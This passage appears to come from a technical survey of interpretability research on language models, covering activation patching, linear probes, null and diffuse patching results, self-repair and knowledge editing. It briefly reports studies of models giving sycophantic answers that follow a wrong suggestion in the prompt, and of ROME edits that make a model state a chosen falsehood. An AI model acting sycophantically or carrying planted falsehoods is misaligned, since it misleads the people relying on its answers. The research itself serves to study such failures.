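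The results for questions with two possible answers fit this worry. On Boolean expressions, Llama got 100 percent right with its own directions, in about three tokens, and 7 percent with the average of failed states. If the failed states only lacked the answer, the model should still guess right about half the time, unless it often gave no readable answer. A useful control would build directions for a wrong answer in the same way. If the model gave that answer just as reliably, the method would measure how easily the model can be steered toward an answer rather than what information it contains.

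GSM8K is less exposed to this problem, because the answer can be any number and few states would produce a given wrong one. It also separates mode from content most clearly. A direction averaged over hundreds of problems with different answers cannot contain each problem's answer, yet it raised accuracy by 23 points in Llama and 24 in Qwen, about a third of the gain from using each problem's own direction. Mode switching may account for more than that, since He and colleagues had much more success with one shared feature.

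The rest of the gain depends on the individual problem, but this doesn't show that the direction carries a finished answer. In one problem, Ali has $21 and receives half of Leila's $100. Llama's direct answer was 121. With the problem's own direction, it wrote "add $21 and $50" and reached 71. The direction could have supplied that plan, or only enough for the model to work it out from the question. On GSM8K, Llama's replies averaged 39 tokens, so it was usually still writing out some of the calculation.

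Mehrafarin and Konstas also trained a model to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone. The predicted direction did not raise accuracy, so building one that does still requires knowing the correct answer first.

### When the written solution is wrong

Some donor states repaired the direct run even though they came from a wrong written solution. This happened for all but six of the 211 problems that Llama got wrong when reasoning. On average, 12.6 percent of the patches for these problems worked. Patches from correct solutions worked more often, but the problems Llama solved correctly may also have been easier.

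Mehrafarin and colleagues take this to mean that the hidden states contained information that the written solution did not use. Their examples allow a simpler explanation, which is that the model made a slip and the patch gave it a second attempt at a kind of problem it usually solves. In one problem, George has 200 bananas and 45 percent more pears. The original solution calculated 145 percent of 200 as 0.145 × 200 and got 29 pears. After a patch from the word "find", the direct run calculated 45 percent of 200, added the resulting 90 to 200, and reached the correct total of 490 fruits.

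Nine of the ten printed repairs include working of this kind. In the tenth, a problem about birthday candles, the patched model output only "12", the correct cost in dollars. But one of the boys in the problem is 12 years old, so the model may have copied the number from the question.

The follow-up repaired 64 percent of the questions that Llama got wrong with both prompts, and 70 percent for Qwen, but it used the correct answers to choose those directions. If a state from a wrong solution leads to recovery, the model can reach the right answer from that state. An experiment meant to show that the answer was already present should take the donor state from after the mistake and limit the patched reply to the number alone. Its success rate would also have to exceed that of states from unrelated problems.

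## Why can a probe find the answer when patching it in changes nothing?

When asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, many language models recommend walking, overlooking that the car has to be there too. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* argues that models often represent such an unstated constraint without using it. In two open models, a probe could detect from a hidden state whether the constraint applied. Copying a state from a prompt that spelled out the constraint shifted Qwen3-14B strongly towards the right answer, but had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers conclude that GPT-OSS-20B holds the constraint in its hidden states, but that its output does not depend on it.

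The same two results could also occur if the probe reads something other than the constraint, if the patch went to the wrong place, or if the score missed the effect.

### Four versions of each question

The researchers used 100 scenarios, each with a tempting answer and an unstated constraint that rules it out. Each scenario has four versions, including a "removed" version in which the constraint no longer applies. In the removed version of the car wash question, for example, the car might already be at the car wash.

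| Version | Content | Qwen3-14B correct | GPT-OSS-20B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | The constraint applies but is unstated | 76% | 77% |
| Removed | The constraint no longer applies | 77% | 87% |
| Explicit | Active, plus a sentence stating the constraint | 94% | 94% |
| Filler | Active, plus a neutral sentence of similar length | 69% | 69% |

The removed version reveals which models give the cautious answer regardless of the question. Llama 4 got 79 percent of the active questions right but only 51 percent of the removed ones. The filler version shows that the explicit sentence helps because of its content, not because it makes the prompt longer.

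The researchers then applied four tests to the state at the last token of the prompt:

- **Knowledge:** a linear probe can tell active from removed prompts with at least 80 percent accuracy, on scenarios it was not trained on.
- **Symmetry:** the probe's accuracy differs by no more than 5 percentage points between the two versions.
- **Routing:** the further a state lies along the probe's direction, the more the model favours the right answer over the tempting one, with a rank correlation of at least 0.30.
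- **Repair:** copying the explicit prompt's state into the active run, at the layer where the probe works best, moves the model towards the right answer by more than 1 nat and changes removed prompts by no more than 1 nat.

| Result | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 94.5% (layer 27) | 88.0% (layer 20) |
| Difference between versions | 1.1 points | 2.4 points |
| Routing correlation at that layer | 0.125 | 0.224 |
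| Active: preference for the right answer before and after the patch | +1.40, +7.78 | +0.49, +0.42 |
| Removed: preference before and after the patch | +1.66, +0.82 | +0.05, +0.07 |

Both models pass the first two tests and fail the third, and only Qwen passes the fourth. The results of the last two tests are hard to reconcile because the routing correlation is lower in the model that the patch repairs. GPT-OSS-20B's correlation reaches 0.302 at its best layer, just above the threshold.

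The routing test may also be the wrong test. The score seems to measure how strongly the model prefers whichever answer is right, since its average is positive for both versions. If so, a model that used the constraint perfectly would score high on both versions, and a correlation calculated over both could be close to zero.

### The recipient already had the constraint

In the repair test, the constraint applies in both the donor and recipient prompts. If the probe is right about GPT-OSS-20B, the recipient's state already encodes that the constraint applies, and the patch replaces it with another state that encodes the same thing. We should then expect little change whether or not later layers use this information.

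A better test of whether the model uses the information the probe reads would be to copy a state from the removed version into the active one, because the two states differ in that information. If later layers depend on it, the model's answer should shift towards walking.

By the same reasoning, the 6.4 nats in Qwen3-14B must come from a difference between the explicit and active states. The explicit state might represent the constraint more strongly, or it might already contain the decision to drive. Either a finished decision to drive or a simple signal that the constraint applies should push the removed prompts strongly towards driving, but their average change was only −0.84 nats.

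This fits better with a state that makes later layers check the requirement against the recipient's own text, much like the transferred questions in Variengien and Winsor's experiments. Large changes in opposite directions could also have cancelled out in the average. Patching from a donor with an unrelated scenario could test whether the state carries a general instruction to check the requirement. The paper mentions a control with shuffled donors and sweeps over layers and positions, but gives no results for them.

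Asking a model to reason in writing is much less selective than this patch. When the researchers told ten other models to reason step by step, average accuracy rose by about 1 percentage point on active questions but fell by more than 40 points on removed questions. The models usually mentioned the constraint, even where it did not apply.

### A score that may miss the decision

The null result in GPT-OSS-20B may have a simpler cause. The model normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it may not have started computing its answer by the last token of the prompt. On removed prompts, its average preference for the right answer was only 0.05 nats, although it answered 87 percent of them correctly. On active prompts, the preference was higher but the accuracy was lower. This preference score therefore seems to be a poor predictor of the model's final answers.

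If so, the explicit run would also show hardly any preference at that token, and the patch would have no gap to close. The choice of layer makes this more likely, because only about four layers remain after layer 20, and a patch after the final layer would reproduce the explicit run's preference exactly. If the two runs differed much, a patch at layer 20 should usually have closed some of the gap. The paper does not report the preference in the explicit runs, which is the first number to check.

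The averages also cover all 100 scenarios. Both models already answered about three quarters of the active questions correctly, and the average recipient favoured the right answer before any patch. The effect on the failures alone could be larger or smaller.

Finally, the researchers patched one position at one layer, which they chose because the probe was most accurate there. In GPT-OSS-20B they patched layer 20, but layer 7 ties with it, and the probe's accuracy stays between 86 and 88 percent from layer 4 to layer 24. Probe accuracy is therefore little reason to patch layer 20 rather than another layer in that range.

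### Reading the wording

The probe may be detecting wording instead of the constraint, because the active and removed prompts it learned to distinguish differ in their wording as well as in whether the constraint applies. In GPT-OSS-20B, its accuracy rises from 56 percent at layer 0 to 82 percent at layer 2, which is already enough to pass the knowledge test. A state that early in the network is more likely to reflect particular words than an inference about what a car wash requires.

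The researchers kept all versions of a scenario together when they split the data, so the probe could not memorise scenarios. It could still learn phrases that recur across the removed versions, such as "already there". The symmetry test would not reveal this, because a probe that relies on such phrases could be equally accurate on both versions. Two other checks would help. One is to test whether the probe is more accurate than a classifier trained only on the words of the prompts. The other is to apply the probe to the explicit and filler prompts, where it should predict that the constraint applies.

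### A verdict on the wrong side of the cut-off

Other research suggests several ways an answer could be readable without affecting the reply. In the logic experiment by Villuri and colleagues, the smallest model answered YES to all 1,200 questions, even though its logits separated valid from invalid conclusions fairly well. The difference between its YES and NO logits averaged 4.6 standard deviations above the cut-off.

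If a model answers YES whether or not the conclusion is valid, patching would look like a complete failure if we counted only changed answers. Suppose we copy a state from a run with an invalid conclusion into a run with a valid one. Even if we patched after the final layer, the answer would still be YES, because every donor run ended in YES. But the logit difference would change, so it is safer to report both the logit difference and the number of changed answers.

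Adding four worked examples to the prompt brought the average logit difference to within 0.01 standard deviations of the cut-off and raised accuracy to 82 percent, while the model ranked the conclusions in largely the same order. A prompt with examples could therefore serve as a donor, but patching in its state might repair the answer merely by correcting the model's bias towards YES. We could test this with a donor that contains examples but has the opposite verdict. The model should give the donor's verdict if the patch carries the verdict, and the recipient's if the patch only corrects the bias.

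Villuri and colleagues varied the wording, the answer words and the order of the options in five models. Across 90 combinations, accuracy fell as the distance from the cut-off grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. But some failures had other causes. When the answers were arbitrary letters instead of words, a 4-billion-parameter model ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards for one order of the options, which no new cut-off can fix. An 8-billion-parameter model lost accuracy because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO.

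They also checked how much of the probe's success depended on logic by removing the premises, which made it impossible to tell whether the conclusion followed. The probe still ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 82 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent with the premises. Much of what the probe detected was apparently how plausible the conclusion sounded. It depended more on the premises when the invalid conclusion only swapped who did what, scoring 59 percent without them and 92 percent with them.

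### A value lost in a long prompt

Models can also fail to report something that the prompt states. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave small models prompts that set KEY1 to "apple" and then KEY2 to "banana", with filler after each, and then asked for KEY1. The filler repeated the wrong value 12 times. With 256 tokens of filler after each key, Qwen2.5-3B answered 20 percent of these questions correctly. Most of its wrong answers came from a list of about 50 possible values.

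For these errors, a probe on the final layer identified the right value 74 percent of the time. The researchers compare this with the 2 percent expected from guessing among 50 values, and conclude that the model has the answer but does not route it to the output. A fairer baseline is about 50 percent, because a probe could reach that by guessing if the state recorded only which two values the prompt had assigned. The probe's 74 percent is still above this baseline, but its accuracy fell to 39 percent when the filler was twice as long.

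In a second task, the prompt assigned three values to the same key in turn and asked for the first. When the model answered incorrectly, the probe was right 35 percent of the time, about what it would get by guessing among the three values.

The probe also worked only near the output, and its accuracy at layer 18 was 8 percent. In the final layer, the right value may have had the second-highest logit, behind the repeated value. That would be a bias towards recent or frequent words, similar to the misplaced cut-off, and we could detect it from the logits without a probe.

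Karim and colleagues also patched activations between prompts that were identical except for the filler. They copied the attention or feed-forward output of one layer at a time, in the last eight layers of three models. The best attention output had a restoration score of 0.18 in Qwen, 0.23 in Llama and 0.36 in Gemma, so no single component repaired most of the loss.

In the last layer of Qwen and Gemma, copying the feed-forward output from the successful run into the failing run gave scores of about −0.2, meaning it made the answer worse. If the failing run's feed-forward output had caused the error, replacing it should have helped. The result therefore counts against the researchers' interpretation that late feed-forward layers corrupt the answer. Perhaps these layers push down whichever value is ahead, which in the successful run is the right one.

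With 1,024 tokens of filler, repeating the correct value every 128 tokens raised Qwen's score from 0 to 399 out of 400. This shows that the model can report a value stated nearby, but not that the distant value had reached the last token in the original run. The researchers designed controls that repeat an irrelevant or a wrong value instead, but report no results for them.

### One direction for the right option, another for the chosen one

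On multiple-choice questions, a model's state can contain two signals at the same position, one for the right option and one for the option the model is about to choose. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained a separate probe for each in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, calling them the knowledge probe and the prediction probe.

They then changed the state $h$ so that the prediction probe's scores for the options matched the knowledge probe's, while moving the state as little as possible:

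$$\min_{h'} \|h' - h\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad W_{\text{pred}}^\top h' = W_{\text{know}}^\top h$$

Here $h'$ is the new state, and each matrix $W$ contains one direction per option. (The full method also includes a constant for each option.) The table shows the accuracy of the unchanged model, the knowledge probe, and the model after this change at one layer.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Its probe | Llama, changed | Qwen2.5 7B | Its probe | Qwen, changed |
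|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 57% | 76% | 68% | 59% | 80% | 61% |
| BBQ-Age (age stereotypes) | 60% | 89% | 74% | 83% | 93% | 84% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 33% | 37% | 35% | 48% | 50% | 50% |

The knowledge probe seems more likely to have learned something about the test than to reveal facts the model fails to state. If it revealed such facts, its advantage over the model should be largest on tests of factual knowledge, such as school science and medicine, but on most of those it did no better than the model. In BBQ, the right answer is often that the text does not settle the question. Qwen2.5 7B chose that option in 13 to 27 percent of cases, and its knowledge probes chose it in 38 to 51 percent. A probe trained on labelled examples can learn how often that option is correct, information the model was not given. Probes trained on one test also transferred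 poorly to most others.

The gains from changing the state show that the prediction directions affect the answer and that the knowledge probe is often right, but they do not settle this question. If the researchers had trained the knowledge probe to pick wrong options, the same procedure should have made the model worse.

In slides on this work, Park and colleagues report that the two sets of directions are nearly perpendicular in later layers, and that their misalignment almost perfectly predicts the size of the gap across eight tests. Part of this relationship may be automatic, because a knowledge probe that can find no better signal than the model's own choice learns to read that choice, and its scores then agree with the prediction probe's.

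Separate directions for knowledge and choice would still explain why some patches change nothing. If a researcher copies only the part of the donor's state that lies along the knowledge directions, the option the model is about to choose doesn't change. Copying the whole state copies both signals. But in the swapped-label experiment on sycophancy, Llama 3.1 8B had no answer letter at the last token before layer 17, so a whole-state patch can also be too early to include a choice.

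### A patch that works ten layers later

In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one leaving. In "John promised Mary to leave", it is John, although Mary is the nearer noun. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested seven models on 48 sentences of these two kinds in English, Chinese and German. For sentences like the second, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-0.6B answered 25 percent of questions correctly, half the rate expected from guessing. The logit lens gave the correct answer in 67 percent of cases at its best layer, and a probe did so in 90 percent.

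The verb alone determines the answer, so a probe can succeed by recognising "promised". Lu and colleagues tested for this by leaving one verb at a time out of the probe's training data. For sentences of the second kind, the probes on the six smaller models depended heavily on having seen the verb before. Only the probe on Qwen3-14B generalised well. It was correct in every case, while the model got 58 percent right when choosing between paraphrases of these sentences. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 24 sentences of each kind, but this gap is too large to be due to chance.

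In instruction-tuned models, moving the state along the probe's direction had no effect on the answer. Patching whole states helped by 0.37, but only about ten layers after the layer where the probe read the answer. In the base models, the two layers were the same. Someone who patched only where the probe worked best might have concluded that the instruction-tuned models do not use this information at all.

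Lu and colleagues suggest that training moved the point at which the output can use the information. The later patch might also have worked because the donor's state already contained the finished answer by then. A donor sentence with different names could test this, since the model would name someone from that sentence if the patch carried over a finished answer.

### A quantity the network does not pass on

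A network can also contain a readable quantity that has no role in the step a researcher has in mind. The clearest case comes from *Represented Is Not Computed*, in which the researchers trained small transformers from scratch to find a digit of a number in another base. The number 200, for example, is 12 sixteens and 8 ones, so in base 16 its digit at position 0 is 8 and its digit at position 1 is 12. For a number $N$, a base $B$ and a position $D$, the answer is

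$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

This formula suggests calculating $B^D$, dividing $N$ by it, rounding down and then taking the remainder. The networks answered 99.8 percent of new questions correctly, and linear probes found the result of each step in their states. At the token for $D$, probes explained all of the variation in $B^D$ and 96 percent of the variation in the quotient $N/B^D$. These results are consistent with the network calculating the quotient there and sending it to the output, but they don't establish that it does.

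The researchers tested this by patching only what the output positions read from the token for $D$, at every layer. Suppose the correct answer is 12, which is digit 1 of 200 in base 16, and the donor prompt replaces 200 with 100, for which the answer is 6. If the output received the quotient from the token for $D$, the patch should change the answer to 6. But the networks always kept their original answer when the donor differed only in $N$ or only in $B$. When the donor differed only in $D$, they switched to the donor's answer in 99.8 percent of cases. The output therefore reads the digit position from this token, and nothing that depends on the number or the base.

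The quotient was readable partly because of how transformers are built. Probes could already recover much of it from networks with random weights, and training closed at most a third of the gap between that and a perfect reading. A linear formula using $N$, $B$ and $D$ directly explained only half of the quotient's variation, so the probes' success on random networks was not just because the quotient is easy to estimate from the inputs.

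These networks are tiny, and the researchers do not rule out that the output positions calculate the quotient themselves. But the patch itself worked, since it changed the answer almost every time when the donor had a different $D$. The null result for $N$ and $B$ is therefore far more informative than the one for GPT-OSS-20B, where no patch at that site had any effect.

### How to read a null patch

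These cases suggest an order in which to check a patch that changes nothing:

1. **Check that there was something to restore.** Use only prompts the model fails, and compare the outputs of the donor and recipient runs at the point of measurement. If they barely differ, measure later, where the model commits to its answer. Look at logits as well as changed answers, since a misplaced cut-off can hide an effect.
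2. **Apply the probe to both states.** If it gives the same reading for the donor and the recipient, the patch did not change the property in question, and the null result says nothing about whether the model uses it.
3. **Test the probe.** Compare it with a classifier that sees only the text, with a probe on an untrained network, and with the model's own logits. Then try it on new wordings.
4. **Patch elsewhere.** Try other layers and positions, and several together, since the network may hold a second copy of the information that makes a single patch ineffective.
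5. **Change only the property.** Choose donors that differ from the recipient in what the probe reads and in as little else as possible, and repeat the patches from step 4.

The last three steps help to distinguish the main explanations.

| Test | Unused representation | Wrong patch site | Probe artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe compared with a text-only classifier, on new wordings | Does better | Does better | Does no better |
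| Whole-state patches elsewhere | May restore the answer | Restore the answer at some site | May restore the answer |
| Donors that differ only in the property | No effect at any site | Answer follows the property at some site | Says nothing about the probe's signal |

A successful patch at another site doesn't show that the first site was wrong, because a whole state contains much more than the property the probe reads. Only the last test can show that the answer depends on that property. More than one explanation can be true of the same model. For example, in the smaller instruction-tuned models that had to work out who leaves, the probe may have been reading the verb, and the researchers may also have needed to patch a later layer.

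## What do localized and diffuse losses say about the cause?

A loss is localized if patching a few components, or a few layers and positions, restores the answer. It is diffuse if no small patch does, although patching many layers or positions together may. A localized loss need not have a single cause, such as one attention head that blocks the answer, and a diffuse loss can still have a specific cause. A localized result is consistent with most of the six explanations for a lost answer.

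### What each explanation predicts

The table covers errors on questions that the model answers correctly when they are worded differently. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls these errors semantic illusions, to distinguish them from errors where the model has no accessible memory of the fact. Removing a component means setting its output in the failing run to zero or to an average value. The entries describe the simplest version of each explanation and leave out last-token patches in the final layers, which restore almost any answer.

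| Explanation | Early patch at the subject | Patch at the last token | Back-patching | Decoding the failing run | Removing a component | Hard to tell from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieved | Restores the answer | Works once the donor's state holds the answer | Little effect | Answer appears nowhere | Little effect | Probe artefact |
| Too late | Restores the answer | Works once the donor's state holds the answer | Restores the answer | Answer appears late | Little effect | Never retrieved, if decoding misses the late answer |
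| Displaced | Little effect | Works at or after the layers that displace it | Uncertain | Answer appears, then falls behind | Restores the answer if one component displaces it | Withheld |
| Present but unread | Little effect | Works only near the output | Uncertain | Answer remains to the end | Little effect | Withheld |
| Withheld | Little effect | Works at or after the layers that withhold it | Little effect | Answer appears and may remain to the end | Restores the answer if one component withholds it | Displaced, or present but unread |
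| Probe artefact | Restores the answer | Works once the donor's state holds the answer | Little effect | Only the probe finds the answer | Little effect | Never retrieved |

If the model answers correctly under another wording, it has the fact, and the only mistake is assuming that the failing run contained it. Patches should then give the same results as when the model never retrieved the fact. The back-patching column is the least certain, because moving a state to an earlier layer may also strengthen a weak recall.

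Learned withholding and an ordinary bottleneck are the hardest causes to tell apart. Suppose that answers about bands reach the end of the prompt through one attention head. When the prompt is worded unusually, this head might attend to the wrong token and fail to carry "Oasis" there. Or the model might have been trained not to name bands in certain contexts, and the same head might implement this by attending to a different token. Both losses are localized, and patching the head repairs both. Removing the head doesn't distinguish them either. The result depends on whether the head promotes a wrong answer or only fails to pass on the right one, and either can happen with both causes.

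Patching shows the mechanism in the finished network, but these two cases differ in how training produced that mechanism. Comparing the model with a version from before the training in question would give better evidence, as in the comparison of opinion heads in base and trained models. It would also help to vary topic and wording separately to see which one the failure follows.

### How much one localized result should change

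Suppose patching the last token in a narrow band of middle layers closes most of the gap between the two runs. The table gives invented values for the probability of each explanation before this result and the probability that each would produce it. Each explanation's updated probability is the product of these two values divided by the sum of the products, 0.44.

| Explanation | Before | Chance of a localized result | After |
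|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieved | 30% | 0.4 | 27% |
| Too late | 10% | 0.4 | 9% |
| Displaced | 20% | 0.6 | 27% |
| Present but unread | 10% | 0.2 | 5% |
| Withheld | 10% | 0.6 | 14% |
| Probe artefact | 20% | 0.4 | 18% |

No explanation's probability changes by more than about 7 percentage points. Displacement remains twice as probable as withholding because both predict the result equally well. No number of additional localized results would change that ratio.

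A comparison with the base model could help distinguish withholding from displacement. Suppose the loss is absent before fine-tuning, and that this result is three times as likely under withholding as under displacement. The odds would then shift from 2 to 1 in favour of displacement to 3 to 2 in favour of withholding.

### Several routes to one fact

Researchers often interpret a sharp peak as marking where a model stores or retrieves a fact. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) tested how many layers need to process the subject of a prompt. It used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each with 2,000 prompts that the model answered correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

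Their first operation, called lock, copies the subject's state after one layer into all later layers at the same position. If the model still answers "German", those later layers did not need to process the name any further. On average, the earliest layer where this worked was 4.6 of 32 in Llama and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen.

The other operation, isolate, tests which earlier layers are necessary. The chosen layers process Merkel's state, each passing its output directly to the next chosen layer. The layers in between receive states from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. A search then skips as many layers as it can without losing the correct answer. In the paper's example, the model answers "English" if Merkel's state jumps directly to layer 5, but still answers correctly if the state jumps to layer 4 and from there to layer 8.

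The paths had an average of 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the starting vector. A third of Llama's paths and 79 percent of Qwen's skipped at least one layer. When the search continued into later layers, it found a different working path for 80.1 percent of prompts in Llama and 82.7 percent in Qwen. These alternatives were longer and ended much deeper, around layers 14 and 18. For about a third of prompts, the beginning of one path could be joined to the end of the other.

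This weakens both halves of the assumption about peaks. If retrieving one fact takes several steps, copying the output of any single layer may do little, so the curve will be flat even though the missing information is very specific. If the model can retrieve the fact in several ways, a patch that works at layer 12 shows that the rest of the network can use what the patch supplies, but the original run may have gone wrong at layer 5.

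Hochman and colleagues note that models may not use the alternative paths in normal runs. The depth of those paths depends on the method. When skipped layers received Merkel's own most recent state instead of Gates's, the alternative paths ended three to four layers later. The model answered every prompt correctly, so the experiment shows which paths can work, but not which ones fail when the model loses an answer.

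### Why removing a component may change little

Redundancy also affects what happens when researchers remove a component. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when one attention layer is removed, another compensates, which is called self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) showed that this also happens with single attention heads in several model families. The repair is usually incomplete, but it varies greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeds the removed head's original effect. A backup can be hard to find because, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proves, a fully dormant one may look exactly like an irrelevant component until the main components are removed.

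The name suggests that the network reacts to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing needs to react. They had four models judge whether statements were true and found that one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the signal $\lambda$ from these core neurons, where 1 is its normal value, 0 is neutral between true and false, and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. The contribution of a later component followed a straight line:

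$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $a$ is what the component contributes independently of the core, and $\gamma$ is how strongly it responds to the core. Of 81 later components, 52 had a negative $\gamma$, meaning they normally counteract the core, and 16 had a positive one. In an invented example, the core adds 4 logits and a later component with a negative $\gamma$ subtracts 1.5 in response. Neutralizing the core removes both effects, so the output falls by only 2.5 logits. The later component has only stopped subtracting, but it can appear to have repaired part of the damage.

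Conversely, patching the core back into a failing run also restores the counterweight, so the restoration score understates what the core itself contributes. Ahmad and colleagues tested mainly this task and read the verdict from a single token. Other tasks may behave differently.

Patching a component and removing it can give different results even without counterweights. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves this for a simplified network in which the components' contributions add up independently. Patching a component changes the output by the difference between its donor and recipient contributions, while removing it changes the output by only its recipient contribution.

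Suppose two heads each add 3 to the right answer's lead in the successful run and subtract 1 from it in the failing run. The lead is +6 in the successful run and −2 in the failing run. Patching either head into the failing run gives 3 − 1 = +2, which restores the answer. Removing either head leaves a lead of −1 in the failing run and +3 in the successful run, so neither run's answer changes. A researcher would therefore think each head was decisive after only patching, but that neither mattered after only removing heads.

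Something similar happens in GPT-2 Small when it completes sentences about John and Mary. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found that restoring one head in the failing run raised the logit difference by 2.6, more than any other head. Breaking the same head in the successful run lowered it by only 0.3. The effect of a group of heads can be even harder to predict, because heads interact in ways that their individual scores cannot show. Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered the logit difference by about 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68.

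However, redundancy is not universal. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits that four models use to process whether a noun refers to something animate, then searched the rest of each network for a backup. The search found no compact backup, but it could have missed a more widely spread one.

### The best place to edit a fact

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing the network there should be the best way to change the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J gets right. It used ROME, a method by Meng and colleagues that changes the weights of one feed-forward layer so that the model outputs a chosen falsehood, such as that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. For each fact, it compared how well the edit worked at a layer with how large the causal tracing effect was at that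 layer.

Tracing results hardly predicted editing success. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the two was −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average success was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The researchers also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact, where success varied more, but tracing still explained at most 3.2 additional percentage points of the variation.

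Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing shows where information passes through the network, which can differ from where an edit takes effect. Hochman and colleagues add that an edit may work by changing any step needed to retrieve the fact, wherever the fact is stored.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) studied 16 heads that probes had linked to truthfulness in a 7-billion-parameter model. Adding simple steering vectors to these heads made answers more truthful, while doing the same to random heads often had no noticeable effect. But with optimized edits, random heads often worked just as well. Among 24 single heads chosen at random, editing any one of five was as effective as training the whole model for truthfulness, and none of the five had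 scored well with the probes.

If an edit would work almost anywhere, its success at one place is no evidence about that place. This is less of a problem for ordinary patches, because nobody has optimized the donor's state to produce the answer. It is still a problem for learned directions and for any patch chosen from a large search.

Tracing does sometimes find the layers that are best to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation between how much a layer mattered in tracing and how well edits to it worked was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), layers and words with larger tracing effects also gave better edits. The relationship seems to depend on the model, so a layer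 where a patch repairs an answer is a candidate for retraining, but retraining it still needs to be tested.

### Early repair and late failure

In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on models that fail maths problems when the text contains typos, scanning errors or similar damage. For each layer, they measured how much the damage changed the hidden states, how often copying in the state from the undamaged text repaired the answer, and whether training an adapter (a small set of extra weights) there improved accuracy.

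They first patched all layers at once and trusted a model's results only if this repaired at least 80 percent of failures. Three of the five main models did not meet this standard. In the other two, single-layer patches worked best at early layers (1 to 8 in Phi-3.5 and around 1 in Llama 3 8B).

The failure became visible in much later layers. Up to layer 14, the damage had changed Phi-3.5's states about as much on problems it still got right as on problems it got wrong. The two groups separated at layers 20 to 27 and differed most at layers 28 to 32.

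These results are compatible. The damage enters with the text, so an early patch can probably replace it before later layers build on it. The late separation shows where the effect on the answer becomes visible. Across layers, patching tended to be less successful where the change was larger, with correlations of −0.72 to −0.88. However, neighbouring layers are so similar that each correlation rests on the equivalent of three to five independent observations.

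Adapters did not work in either of the places one might expect them to. The researchers trained them in windows of about five layers, using damaged problems. The table shows the change in accuracy on damaged problems, in percentage points.

| Layers with an adapter | Phi-3.5 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −2.5 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −6.4 |
| Deepest window | +0.2 | +1.1 |

Labiosa and colleagues explain that a patch supplies the exact clean state for one problem, while an adapter changes the processing of every problem, including undamaged ones. Early changes also affect all later layers. They conclude that the layers flagged by their diagnostics are the worst places for an adapter. The evidence is mixed for the layers flagged by patching. In Llama, the worst adapter window overlaps with the layers where patches worked, but in Phi-3.5 the worst result, −5.3 points, came from the window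 just after them.

### Flat and partial results

A flat patching curve needs as much scrutiny as one with a peak. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* patches single layers from a donor run, where the correct word is appended to the question, into a recipient run, where a wrong word is appended. No layer stood out, and the average score was about 0 in Llama 2 13B and about 0.2 in Mistral 7B.

A third model, StableLM-2 1.6B, scored about 1 at every layer and 1.38 on one group of questions. The paper excludes this model because the software copied states from the wrong layers and so inserted nearly finished states at every layer.

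The exclusion may be justified, but the scores near 0 are also puzzling. According to the paper, the two runs differ only in their last token. If so, the states at all earlier positions are identical, and copying the last token's state at any layer should reproduce the correct run exactly and give a score of 1. Lower scores would be possible if the appended answers had several tokens, and the sample answers in the paper are whole sentences. Until this is resolved, the null result is weak evidence that the processing is diffuse. A null result can also occur when there was nothing to restore at the point of measurement, as may have happened with GPT-OSS-20B.

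Partial repairs can be just as ambiguous. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) patched Gemma 2 2B on multiple-choice questions where the prompt suggested a wrong answer. Without a patch, the model avoided sycophancy 49 percent of the time. Copying states from the plain prompt at all layers and positions raised this to 86 percent, while patching only layer 20 raised it to 65 percent. Patching one layer therefore achieved 43 percent of the full patch's improvement.

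This looks like a partly diffuse loss, but the researchers report patching only one layer on its own, and patching another might have worked better. The difference may also arise while the model generates its reply. If the layer 20 patch covered every position, the layers above it received the same input as with the full patch, so the first token of the reply should have been the same. When generating later tokens, however, the model could still attend to the suggested answer in the unpatched layers below 20. Irpan and colleagues attribute the failures that remained after the full patch to factual errors or to the model attending to the suggestion after patching stopped.

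### One diffuse loss or many localized ones?

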